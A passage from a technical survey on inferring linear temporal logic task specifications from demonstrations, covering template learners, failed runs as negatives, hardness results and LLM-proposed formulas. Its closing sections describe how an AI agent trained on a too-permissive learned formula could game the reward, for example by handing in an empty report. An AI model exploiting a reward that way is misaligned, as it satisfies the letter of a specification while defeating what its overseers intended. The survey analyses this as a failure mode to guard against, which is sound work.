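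Neider and Roy describe one way around this, which Roy developed with others. The user sets a size limit, and the learner looks for a formula within that limit that is true on every demonstration and as specific as possible, meaning that no other such formula is strictly stronger. Take the demonstrations ab and aab, a limit of two nodes, and formulas built from letters with X, F and G. The formulas a, F a and F b are true on both words. The learner rules out F a because a is strictly stronger, since every word that begins with a also contains an a. It could return either a or F b, since neither implies the other. The result depends heavily on the limit, because a larger formula can capture more coincidences shared by the demonstrations.

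Most systems that learn from demonstrations supplement them by restricting the formulas, using failed attempts as negative examples, or assuming something about how the demonstrator behaves.

### Candidate lists and templates

The simplest restriction is to consider only a given list of candidates. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) search a large pool of specifications for the one most probable given the demonstrations. Checking each candidate against the demonstrations takes little computation, as we saw earlier, but the learner can't find a specification that isn't on the list.

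It is harder to compute how probable a demonstration is under each candidate formula, because this depends on everything else the demonstrator could have done, and the number of possible courses of action grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia (2019) store these courses of action in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram, which reduces the running time from exponential to polynomial in the episode's length.

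A template describes a much larger set of candidates without listing them. Shah, Kamath and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations*, extend a method that Shah and others introduced in 2018. Their formulas join any number of clauses with ∧, and each clause has one of three forms:

- G s, where s is a condition that must always hold
- r → F d, which means that if a subtask is required, it is eventually done
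- r₁ → (¬d₂ U d₁), which means that if subtask 1 is required, subtask 2 isn't done before it.

The user supplies the propositions, and the learner only has to decide which clauses belong in the formula.

Shah and colleagues collected 71 demonstrations of the table-setting task from six people, who placed up to eight pieces of tableware while a motion-capture system tracked the pieces and the people's wrists. They used 17 propositions: eight for whether each piece was in place, eight for whether the meal required it, and one for whether the wrists were clear of a centrepiece. The correct formula has 12 clauses, which require that the wrists never touch the centrepiece, that every required piece is placed, and that the large plate comes before the small plate, which comes before the bowl. Written out in full, the formula has 63 nodes, far more than the exact learners in the previous section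 can handle.

The template makes this possible. With eight pieces, there are only 65 possible clauses: one for the centrepiece, eight for placing a piece and 56 for putting one piece before another. The template allows about 202 million formulas if the ordering rules must form separate chains, and about 2.4 billion if they may branch like a tree. But one can test each clause separately, so checking all 65 on 71 demonstrations takes only 4,615 tests.

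Shah and colleagues' program draws 10,000 formulas at random, favouring probable ones, and outputs a probability for each. It doesn't simply keep the clauses that every demonstration satisfies, because then one slip by a demonstrator could remove a correct rule.

The method rewards strict formulas to avoid returning the trivial formula "true". The clauses of an N-clause formula can be true or false in 2ᴺ combinations, only one of which satisfies the whole formula. The method treats all the combinations as equally likely by chance, so each extra clause doubles the weight of a demonstration that satisfies the formula. If ten demonstrations satisfy two formulas that differ by one extra clause, the stricter formula gains a factor of 1,024 over the other. In simulated tests, a version without this reward tended to return simple formulas that described little of the task.

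The reward can also lead the learner to mistake a habit for a rule. The correct table-setting formula was always among the five most probable when the prior probabilities favoured separate chains, but when they favoured branching orders, the learner added ordering rules that weren't part of the task. Even with all 71 demonstrations, the most probable formula required the fork to be placed before the spoon. Nobody had asked for this order, but people had followed it in 67 of the demonstrations. Ten demonstrations drawn at random would all follow the false rule 54% of the time.

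The template also excludes many ordinary tasks. It can't express a choice between two ways to finish, or a requirement that applies each time something happens, such as the earlier rule that a delivery follows every pickup.

Shah and colleagues compared their method with TempLogIn, an earlier learner that searches for formulas in order of length. The tests used a simulated agent that had to visit up to five places and avoid five threats. Their method took about 10 minutes with five demonstrations and 90 minutes with 50. TempLogIn took 33 minutes to find formulas with three clauses, and these captured none of the intended behaviour. It didn't finish within 24 hours when it was allowed five clauses.

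### Failed attempts as negative traces

Some training exercises fail, so they provide negative examples without extra effort. Shah and colleagues also applied their template to 24 air-combat missions, each with 18 friendly aircraft; the number of enemies varied. The missions ran in a simulator, and an expert acting as mission commander judged whether each one had achieved three objectives. The learner used 11 propositions, such as "the assigned target is hit".

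They trained the learner on 18 missions at a time and tested it on the other six. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine false positives and false negatives and equal 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Objective | Template learner, new missions | Neural networks, new missions | Template learner, trained and tested on all 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air superiority | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| Destroy the target in time | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
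| Lose at most 25% of friendly aircraft | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.96 |

The learner beat the neural networks, but it scored much lower on new missions than on those it had been trained on, so it had probably learned some patterns specific to the training missions. The formula for the third objective supports this. One clause about friendly losses would have been enough, since one of the propositions recorded them directly. The formula also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons and the friendly side to shoot down 75% of the enemy fighters. Both often happened in missions with few losses, but neither was part of the objective.

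Ghiorzi and colleagues, at the Italian Institute of Technology and the University of Genoa, also used failed runs in their robot experiment. The traces came from the robot performing the task itself, not from human demonstrations, and the aim was to explain its failures. The learner had no template and searched all LTL formulas in order of size.

The 12 propositions came from four measurements. One proposition recorded whether the robot was holding the object, three encoded the battery level as a binary number, and four encoded each of the robot's two coordinates. This encoding affects what a short formula can express. For example, it cannot represent a battery threshold of 30%. The nine-node formula that took 32 seconds to find means roughly that the robot enters the kitchen area and has at least a quarter of its charge left at the next recorded change. The battery condition needs only two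 propositions joined by ∨, because "at least a quarter" means that at least one of the two leading binary digits is 1.

In a simulated museum, Ghiorzi and colleagues caused the failures by blocking one passage at a time. When the robot couldn't reach the person with the object, the learner returned "the robot eventually holds the object". When they blocked the kitchen, it returned a formula of size 3, meaning that the robot ends up in roughly the kitchen area. It returned the same formula when they blocked the charging station, because a robot that runs out of power never reaches the kitchen either. The learner found a formula involving the charging station only after they removed one position variable. In the real-world version, a person refused to hand over the object, and the learner again found that the robot has to hold it.

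These failures were easy to separate from the successes because the experimenters had chosen a single cause for each. Failures in ordinary use may have several causes, and a formula covering them all would probably be larger.

### Assuming an efficient demonstrator

*Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) creates negative traces from successful demonstrations. It uses the idea that if people avoid needless effort, a detour suggests that the task required it.

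In Chou and colleagues' main experiment, a robot arm has to prepare a drink. It presses a button on the tap, grasps the cup and carries it to the customer, and must keep the cup within certain angles after grasping it. They recorded two human demonstrations in virtual reality. Two of the six propositions were distractions: a different cup, and another region where the arm could hand over the drink.

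The cost of a demonstration was the amount of joint movement. They assumed that it was at most 70% higher than the cost of the cheapest correct path. Any path that costs less than 1/1.7, or about 59%, of a demonstration must then break the unknown rules, and the learner can use it as a negative trace. The learner repeats these steps:

1. Find a smallest formula that is true on the demonstrations, false on the negative traces found so far, and consistent with the detours the demonstrator made.
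2. Plan a path that satisfies this formula and costs less than 59% of a demonstration.
3. If there is such a path, add it to the negative traces and start again. Otherwise, output the formula.

The first candidate allowed the arm to visit the button and the cup in either order, and applied the rule about the cup's angle too late. Both mistakes let the planner find more efficient paths. The second candidate corrected the angle rule but still allowed either order, so the planner fetched the cup before pressing the button. The third candidate was the correct formula. Each of these rounds took 30 minutes, and the learner had already tried smaller formula sizes.

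Chou and colleagues give the formula's size as 11, but they count shared parts once and treat "before" and "from then on" as single operators. In the operators used so far, the formula is

(¬cup U button) ∧ (¬customer U cup) ∧ F customer ∧ G(cup → G level),

which has 18 nodes. The extra operators therefore restrict the search in much the same way as a template, because they make the expected patterns short.

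This method can distinguish some habits from rules. Both demonstrations passed through the alternative handover region, but the formula leaves it out because going through it didn't make the path longer. But the learner can also miss a real rule if following it doesn't lengthen the path. In another test, a simulated robot had to collect a mug, go to the coffee machine and then go to a goal. In one building, the machine was on the way to the goal, so the learner didn't infer that the robot had to visit the machine before the goal. It learned the order from a second building, where the demonstrator had to double back.

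The assumption also helped with a simulated quadrotor that had to visit three regions without hitting a building. With one demonstration, the learner confused one of the regions with the building, but with two or more it found the correct 12-node formula. With four, it also recovered the exact boundaries of the regions and the demonstrator's cost function in 44 minutes.

Chou and colleagues prove that the method returns a shortest formula consistent with the demonstrations if the planner always finds a path with a lower objective value when one exists. The planner they used for complicated robots can miss such paths, so the learner may stop too early and return a formula that is too permissive.

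In *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021) also have the learner make up its own examples. The learner alternates between guessing labelled examples that would make the demonstrations more probable and looking for tasks that fit those guesses. They tested the method on automata rather than formulas, and report that one or two expert demonstrations were enough to identify a task.

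### Work from 2026

The word "demonstration" can refer to synthetic traces as well as to a person performing the task. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, from July 2026, a program generated positive and negative traces from known formulas and then altered some of their entries. The traces used only two or three propositions, and the alterations fell within the first few positions.

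One test used the rule that whenever a room is hot and occupied, the air conditioning is on at the next position. In three of four runs, the learner returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and omits the temperature. In the fourth run, it took 73 seconds to return a nine-node formula that was further from the true rule. In six other tests with common patterns, the learner recovered parts of the pattern five times but never the exact formula. The learner let the user name propositions that the formula had to contain, and the comparison method also improved a lot with this help.

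Uncertain traces also make the problem larger. A trace with ten positions and three propositions has 30 entries. If one of them may be wrong, there are 31 possible versions of the trace, and if two may be wrong, there are 466. The solver has to evaluate the unknown formula on every version.

LTL propositions can only be true or false, so numbers such as the robot's coordinates have to be encoded in that form before learning starts. *Mining Beyond the Bools* (2026) addresses this with a richer logic that can also describe how data changes from one position to the next. It converts the traces into a form that standard learners, such as Bolt's combination step, can handle. Specifications learned from at most 20 examples were good enough to generate game-playing programs automatically, and these programs won every game on configurations that weren't used for learning. This is a more demanding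 test than separating the sample, because a specification that only listed differences between the traces would be unlikely to produce a winning player.

Templates have also become more flexible. The learner in *Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* doesn't require the number of assumptions and guarantees as input. It tries combinations in order of the total number of assumptions and guarantees, then allows more literals in each component and starts again. With one to three conditions of each of two kinds and two optional components, there are 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations for each number of literals.

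### How long the inferred tasks are

The table compares the main experiments. Sizes are in tree nodes where the formula is given in full.

| Experiment | Who produced the traces | Propositions | Traces | Source of negatives | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shah and colleagues, table setting | six people | 17 | 71 | none | 12 clauses, 63 nodes |
| Shah and colleagues, air combat | simulator | 11 | 24 | failed missions | up to 7 clauses |
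| Chou and colleagues, drink | people in virtual reality | 6 | 2 | cheaper paths | 4 clauses, 18 nodes |
| Chou and colleagues, quadrotor | simulated quadrotor | 4 | 4 | assumed efficiency | 4 clauses, 12 nodes |
| Ghiorzi and colleagues, kitchen | simulated robot | 12 | successes and failures | failed runs | 9 nodes |

The longest of these tasks, setting the table, has eight subtasks and three ordering rules. The drink task has three stages. A week of office work, by comparison, might involve hundreds of subtasks.

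Ghiorzi and colleagues expected robot traces to have hundreds of positions, but many of these only repeat the previous position, so a trace's length is a poor measure of the task's length. In the table-setting task, if the person puts each piece down once and leaves it there, the facts about the pieces change at most eight times, however slowly the person works. Since the template doesn't use the "next" operator X, merging the repeated positions wouldn't change the truth of any formula it allows.

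The learners' limits depend on how much of the formula the user specifies in advance. Without a template, they run out of computing time and memory first. The exhaustive search of Ghiorzi and colleagues usually fails above 12 to 14 nodes, and Chou and colleagues needed half an hour per round for a formula with four clauses. With a template, a 63-node formula could be learned, and the errors came from the data, as with the fork and the spoon.

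Even a task with 100 subtasks has only 9,900 possible ordering rules, which a computer can check quickly. But people often order unrelated subtasks by habit, so false rules can survive many demonstrations. If the order were random, about ten false rules would survive ten demonstrations, and almost certainly none would survive 30. To find out which habits matter, the learner needs demonstrations that break them, or someone who can say whether the result is still acceptable when they are broken. Somebody also has to decide beforehand what the 100 subtasks are and, usually, how to recognise each one in the recording. The quadrotor's learner worked out the boundaries of the regions, but the researchers had specified that there were four box-shaped regions.

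## Does the hardness limit the inference of long human tasks?

A week of skilled work leaves a long record, and people rarely write down everything that counts as doing it properly. A learner could instead try to infer the requirements from recordings of successful and failed attempts. The hardness results suggest an argument that this can't work for long tasks. It has four premises:

- Long tasks need large formulas.
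- The learner must return a smallest formula.
- Samples recorded from people resemble the worst cases in the hardness proofs.
- The learner has only labelled traces to work with.

If all of these hold and P ≠ NP, no learner can infer long tasks both reliably and quickly.

### Long traces and large formulas

The formula F goal, which means "eventually reach the goal", has size 2 whether reaching the goal takes a minute or a year. The time needed to check the formula grows only in proportion to the trace's length.

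*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (2025), a paper on reinforcement learning, contains two examples that show how little a task's duration affects the size of its formula. "Move to position 1, then to position 2, then to position 3" becomes three nested F's, with size 8 if each position is a single proposition. "Repeatedly monitor region 1 and region 2", a task that never ends, becomes the smaller formula GF r₁ ∧ GF r₂, with size 7.

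A formula's size depends on the number of separate requirements in the task. Keeping a patient's temperature in a safe range for a month takes only two nodes, because it is one requirement that applies all the time. Renovating a house involves many requirements, so tasks like this do need large formulas. Each further subgoal in a nested sequence adds three nodes. Exact learners have proved minimality for formulas of about a dozen nodes at most, which is enough for four ordered subgoals. A hundred subgoals would take 299 nodes.

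### Ten subgoals in a fixed order

Suppose a task has ten subgoals, s₁ to s₁₀, and every successful trace contains each of them exactly once, in this order. The formula

F(s₁ ∧ F(s₂ ∧ … ∧ F s₁₀))

has size 3·10 − 1 = 29. With ten letters and the operators X, F, G, ∧ and ∨, the bound of Mascle and colleagues on the number of formulas up to this size is (4·10 + 20)²⁹ = 60²⁹, or about 4 × 10⁵¹. The bound overcounts, but even the true number, roughly 10²⁹, would keep a computer that tests a billion formulas per second busy for trillions of years.

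The polynomial-time result of Bordais and colleagues for a fixed number of connectives doesn't help much here. The formula has nine connectives, so the crude count of candidates grows as k¹⁹, which is about 6 × 10²⁷ for k = 29.

If we know in advance that the task consists of these ten subgoals in some order, there are only 10! = 3,628,800 candidates, and we don't have to try them all. For each of the 90 ordered pairs of subgoals, we can test whether the first always comes before the second in the successful traces. For 1,000 traces, this takes 90,000 comparisons once we have recorded where each subgoal occurs. If the order is fixed, exactly 45 pairs pass the test, and together they determine the order.

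The same test works if only some of the subgoals have to be in order. A single successful trace leaves 45 candidate pairs, and further traces remove those that were only coincidence or habit. The table compares these ways of searching, and its last column uses the earlier bound for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence.

| What the learner considers | Number of candidates | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|
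| All formulas of up to 29 nodes | at most 4 × 10⁵¹ | about 1,220 |
| Complete orders of ten subgoals | 3,628,800 | about 180 |
| Sets of "before" rules | at most 2⁹⁰, or about 10²⁷ | about 650 |

Even for the class of all formulas, a little over a thousand traces contain enough information, so the obstacle is the search. For the "before" rules, we don't have to search all 10²⁷ sets because we can test each of the 90 rules separately, as we can with the clauses in Shah and colleagues' template.

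This speed depends on not asking for a smallest answer. Suppose we have one successful run, with its steps in order, and some failed runs that each skipped a few steps. To explain all the failures with the fewest steps, we need the shortest subsequence of the successful run that none of the failed runs contains. Mascle and colleagues prove this problem NP-hard by reduction from hitting set. It is trivial with ten steps, which give only 1,023 subsequences to try, but 100 steps give about 10³⁰.

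The "before" rules have the same difficulty. Suppose every run completes all the steps, but each failed run swaps some of the pairs (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and so on. The rule "1 before 2" explains exactly the failures that swapped 1 and 2, so finding the fewest rules that explain every failure is again the hitting set problem, which is NP-hard. The hardness comes from minimizing the number of rules, since keeping every rule that the successful runs obey is easy.

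A restricted class also fails if the task lies outside it. Suppose a task has three steps and b must come in the middle, so people may do them in the order abc or cba. None of the six "before" rules holds in both orders, so the learner accepts any order, including bac. If the sample contains bac as a failed run, the learner can at least report that no set of rules separates the traces. If the sample contains only successes, the learner cannot detect the error.

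### Does the formula have to be the smallest?

Without some control over formula size, the learner could memorise the sample. Accepting a nearly minimal formula may not make the search much easier, since nobody has found a good approximation algorithm for full LTL.

A defender of the argument could even drop this premise. If a human task could be *any* LTL formula, Kearns and Valiant's result would make accurate inference hard in the worst case, however large the learner's formula is. But it is difficult to think of an ordinary task whose formula hides a cryptographic key.

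For simpler classes of tasks, the user can avoid the difficulty by not insisting on the smallest formula. If the ten subgoals have a fixed order, nine rules about neighbouring steps are enough to describe it. The learner that keeps every surviving rule returns 45, five times as many as necessary, but these include every true rule, so it rejects every run that breaks one. With about 650 traces from the same source as the future ones, it also accepts nearly all the good runs.

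Whether extra length matters depends on what the formula is for. A program that monitors new runs can check 45 rules as easily as nine. A person reading the formula will prefer nine, but probably won't mind 11. On benchmark problems, learners without a guarantee, such as Bolt, usually find formulas this close in length to the shortest known one, though most of these problems are much smaller than a week of work.

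### Do recordings of people resemble the hard samples?

Some of the hard samples look nothing like human behaviour. For instance, the words in the three-letter reduction consist almost entirely of repeated copies of ab. The samples in the reduction from set cover are less artificial. Each sample has one success and many failures, and each failure differs from the success in a few places. Reports of accidents or failed experiments can have the same structure, where every failed run deviated from the procedure in several ways and we want to know which deviations mattered.

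The Hamming tasks, the benchmark family closest to this pattern, were among the hardest for Bolt when the traces were long. Human recordings also contain wrong labels, which can make the smallest separating formula much larger.

If failures share a simple cause, as in Ghiorzi and colleagues' robot experiments, a short formula is enough to separate them from the successes. Bolt's success on most benchmark tasks is weak evidence about how it would do on human tasks, because most of the benchmark traces came from known formulas.

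The NP-hardness proofs don't show whether the hardness limits the inference of long human tasks. They don't assign probabilities to samples, so almost all samples could still be easy. An average-case result would have to specify how samples are generated and show that a typical one is hard.

A simple random model suggests how much typical samples can differ from the worst case. It has one successful trace with 100 positions and 1,000 failed traces. At each position, each failed trace has a one-half chance of differing from the successful one, independently of the other positions and traces. As in the set-cover reduction, the learner has to choose positions so that every failed trace differs from the successful one in at least one of them. If it always chooses the position that rules out the most remaining failed traces, it removes about half of them or more at each step, so about ten positions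 are enough. The smallest sufficient set usually has six positions, and a computer can check all of the roughly 1.2 billion sets of six within minutes.

Human failures aren't random in this way. People who skip one safety check are probably more likely to skip others, and such patterns could make the samples easier or harder to learn from. The learner finds a mistake at once if it accounts for most failures, but may have to choose among many explanations that fit nearly equally well if several mistakes almost always occur together. To find out which case is more common, someone would have to run the learners on a large collection of recorded human tasks and measure how their running time grows with the number of subgoals. The table-setting study by Shah and colleagues is too small for this.

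### Asking questions and splitting the task

People who teach a task usually do more than label recordings. The survey *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes two main ways to obtain a formula for a robot. One is to learn it from good and possibly bad examples. The other is to get it from the user, who can write the formula, use structured English, draw it in a graphical interface or have a program translate ordinary language.

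Choosing the traces helps the learner a lot, even if it receives only labels. In the ten-subgoal task, it can take one successful run, swap two neighbouring steps, and ask the user whether the result is still acceptable. If the user rejects all nine such swaps, and the task consists only of "before" rules, the order must be completely fixed. The learner needs nine questions here, compared with about 180 traces in the bound for traces drawn at random.

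Roy and Huang tested this approach on general formulas. Their learner queries traces on which two remaining candidates disagree, so every answer rules out at least one. On 36 target formulas with two to seven nodes, a version that compared all the remaining candidates always found a formula equivalent to the target on every possible trace. Beyond ten initial labels, it needed an average of 6.2 queries when any sequence of events was allowed and 2.5 when the traces had to be possible in a simulated environment.

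The questions reduce the number of labels needed, but not the amount of search. The learner still has to build the list of candidates, and it knew the target's size to within one node. A run took about eight seconds with a limit of eight nodes. When the limit was nine, a single run generated 31.4 million formulas and took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory. At that rate of growth, a 29-node formula is far too large for this search to find. The teacher was also simulated and answered every question correctly, which a person would not always do.

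Splitting the task reduces the search. If a task has 100 ordered subgoals, a single chain has 299 nodes. If we can divide the subgoals into ten phases of ten, we need 11 chains of 29 nodes, one for each phase and one for the order of the phases. Together these chains are slightly larger than the single chain, but the learner can search for each one separately. Since exhaustive search takes exponential time in the size of a formula, 11 searches of size 29 take vastly less time than one of size 299. They are still far too slow without a restricted class such as the "before" rules. Splitting also requires someone to mark where each phase begins and ends in the recordings.

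*Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) uses a similar division for robots. Each demonstration shows a single behaviour, and at deployment the user supplies a formula that combines the behaviours. Training directly on every sequence of K steps chosen from M behaviours would require at least Mᴷ different specifications, which is ten billion for ten steps and ten behaviours. The method avoids this requirement but does not solve the inference problem, because the user has to provide the formula for the long task.

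### Formulas proposed by language models

The hardness results concern finding a formula, while checking one against the traces takes little computation. If a language model can produce the right formula from a description of the task, the learner doesn't have to search for it. A sentence such as "get the manager's approval before you pay the invoice" can replace many traces.

An early version of this idea used the model to label traces rather than to write formulas. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024), in *L*LM*, learn automata from demonstrations and an English description. Their algorithm queries a language model when it needs a trace labeled as acceptable or not. They report that this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed.

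In *NeuroSTAR* (2026), language models write the formulas too. The system works in a loop:

1. Language models translate an English requirement into several candidate LTLf formulas.
2. The system uses automata to find traces on which the candidates disagree.
3. Two panels of language models judge which of these traces fit the English requirement.
4. The system revises each candidate to accept or reject the traces it got wrong, and stops when the candidates are stable and close to each other.

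Judging a trace is easier for a language model than writing a complete formula. But the loop can only correct mistakes on which the candidates differ. If they all misinterpret the requirement in the same way, they agree on every trace and pass the checks automatically. A recording of a person doing the task correctly could expose such a shared mistake, because it doesn't depend on how the models interpret the sentence.

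*Video2STL* (2026) does use recordings. A model that processes images and text turns a video of a task into a sequence of events, then proposes candidate formulas in signal temporal logic. The system uses one set of successful robot runs to fit numerical details, such as distances and time limits, and a separate set to filter out formulas that don't match those runs. The remaining formulas become the reward for training a robot, which may have a different body from the demonstrator in the video.

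Successful runs can show that a formula is too strict, but not that it is too permissive. The formula "true", for example, would pass this filter. The method therefore relies on the model to propose formulas that are specific enough. More generally, a proposed formula that fits all the traces separates the sample, but it may not be the smallest formula that does so, or what the user meant.

Mistakes in language can also make a learner perform worse than it would with labels alone. Roy and Huang's learner can use hints about the task, such as "something required is missing", to order or exclude candidates. When it used hints only to decide which candidates to compare first, wrong hints did no harm if it compared every candidate. When it used them to exclude candidates, wrong hints reduced its success rate from 100% to between 54% and 74%. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by at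 most 16%. Roy and Huang simulated the hints and assumed a correct translation into logic, so their results don't measure how often a language model would get one wrong.

### How failure would look to the user

The failure that the hardness results predict most directly is a timeout, but a timeout doesn't always mean that the learner was far from the answer. Roy and Huang ran a SAT version of their learner 16 times with a limit of nine or ten nodes. It found a correct formula in every run. In 14 of them, it then spent the rest of its ten minutes ruling out other descriptions of the same formulas and didn't finish, so a user who saw only the timeout would have discarded a correct result.

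A learner that doesn't require a small formula may return a huge one that lists particular traces or joins many small exceptions. The user can often detect this by adding more traces. If the formula keeps growing with the sample, it is probably recording differences between the traces. A formula that captures the real rule should stop growing once there are enough traces, unless wrong labels force the learner to add exceptions.

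A small wrong formula is harder to notice, because it looks like a success. Suppose that the last of the ten subgoals is to hand in a report, and that everyone who failed gave up before then. The formula F s₁₀, "eventually hand in the report", then separates the sample perfectly. It has size 2, and an exact learner finds it almost immediately. The mistake arises because the sample contains no one who handed in a report without doing the work, not because the problem is hard.

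F s₁₀ accurately describes the recorded runs, but it is a bad reward for an AI agent because the agent can earn the full reward by handing in an empty report. The earlier guarantee of accuracy doesn't apply here because it assumes that new traces come from the same source as the old ones. An agent trained on the formula produces different traces, and training favours those that satisfy the formula with the least effort.

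Testing the formula on more ordinary runs may not reveal the problem. In one set of experiments, Roy and Huang's learner compared only three candidates at a time and often stopped too early. In the simulated environments, it returned a wrong formula in 135 of 320 attempts. Testing each formula on 60 random runs exposed only three of these mistakes, and testing on 300 exposed 21. The undetected formulas were wrong about at most 0.2% of random runs, but an agent looking for ways to earn reward doesn't act at random.

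A formula can also be right in one setting and wrong in another. In the taxi simulation that Roy and Huang used, a delivery is only possible after a pickup. "Eventually deliver" and "pick up, then deliver" therefore agree on every possible run, so no number of questions about that simulation can distinguish them. If someone reuses the shorter formula in a system that can record a delivery without a pickup, the two formulas no longer always agree. To catch this, the user has to show the learner a run that the original setting never produces, such as a delivery with no passenger, and label it as a failure.
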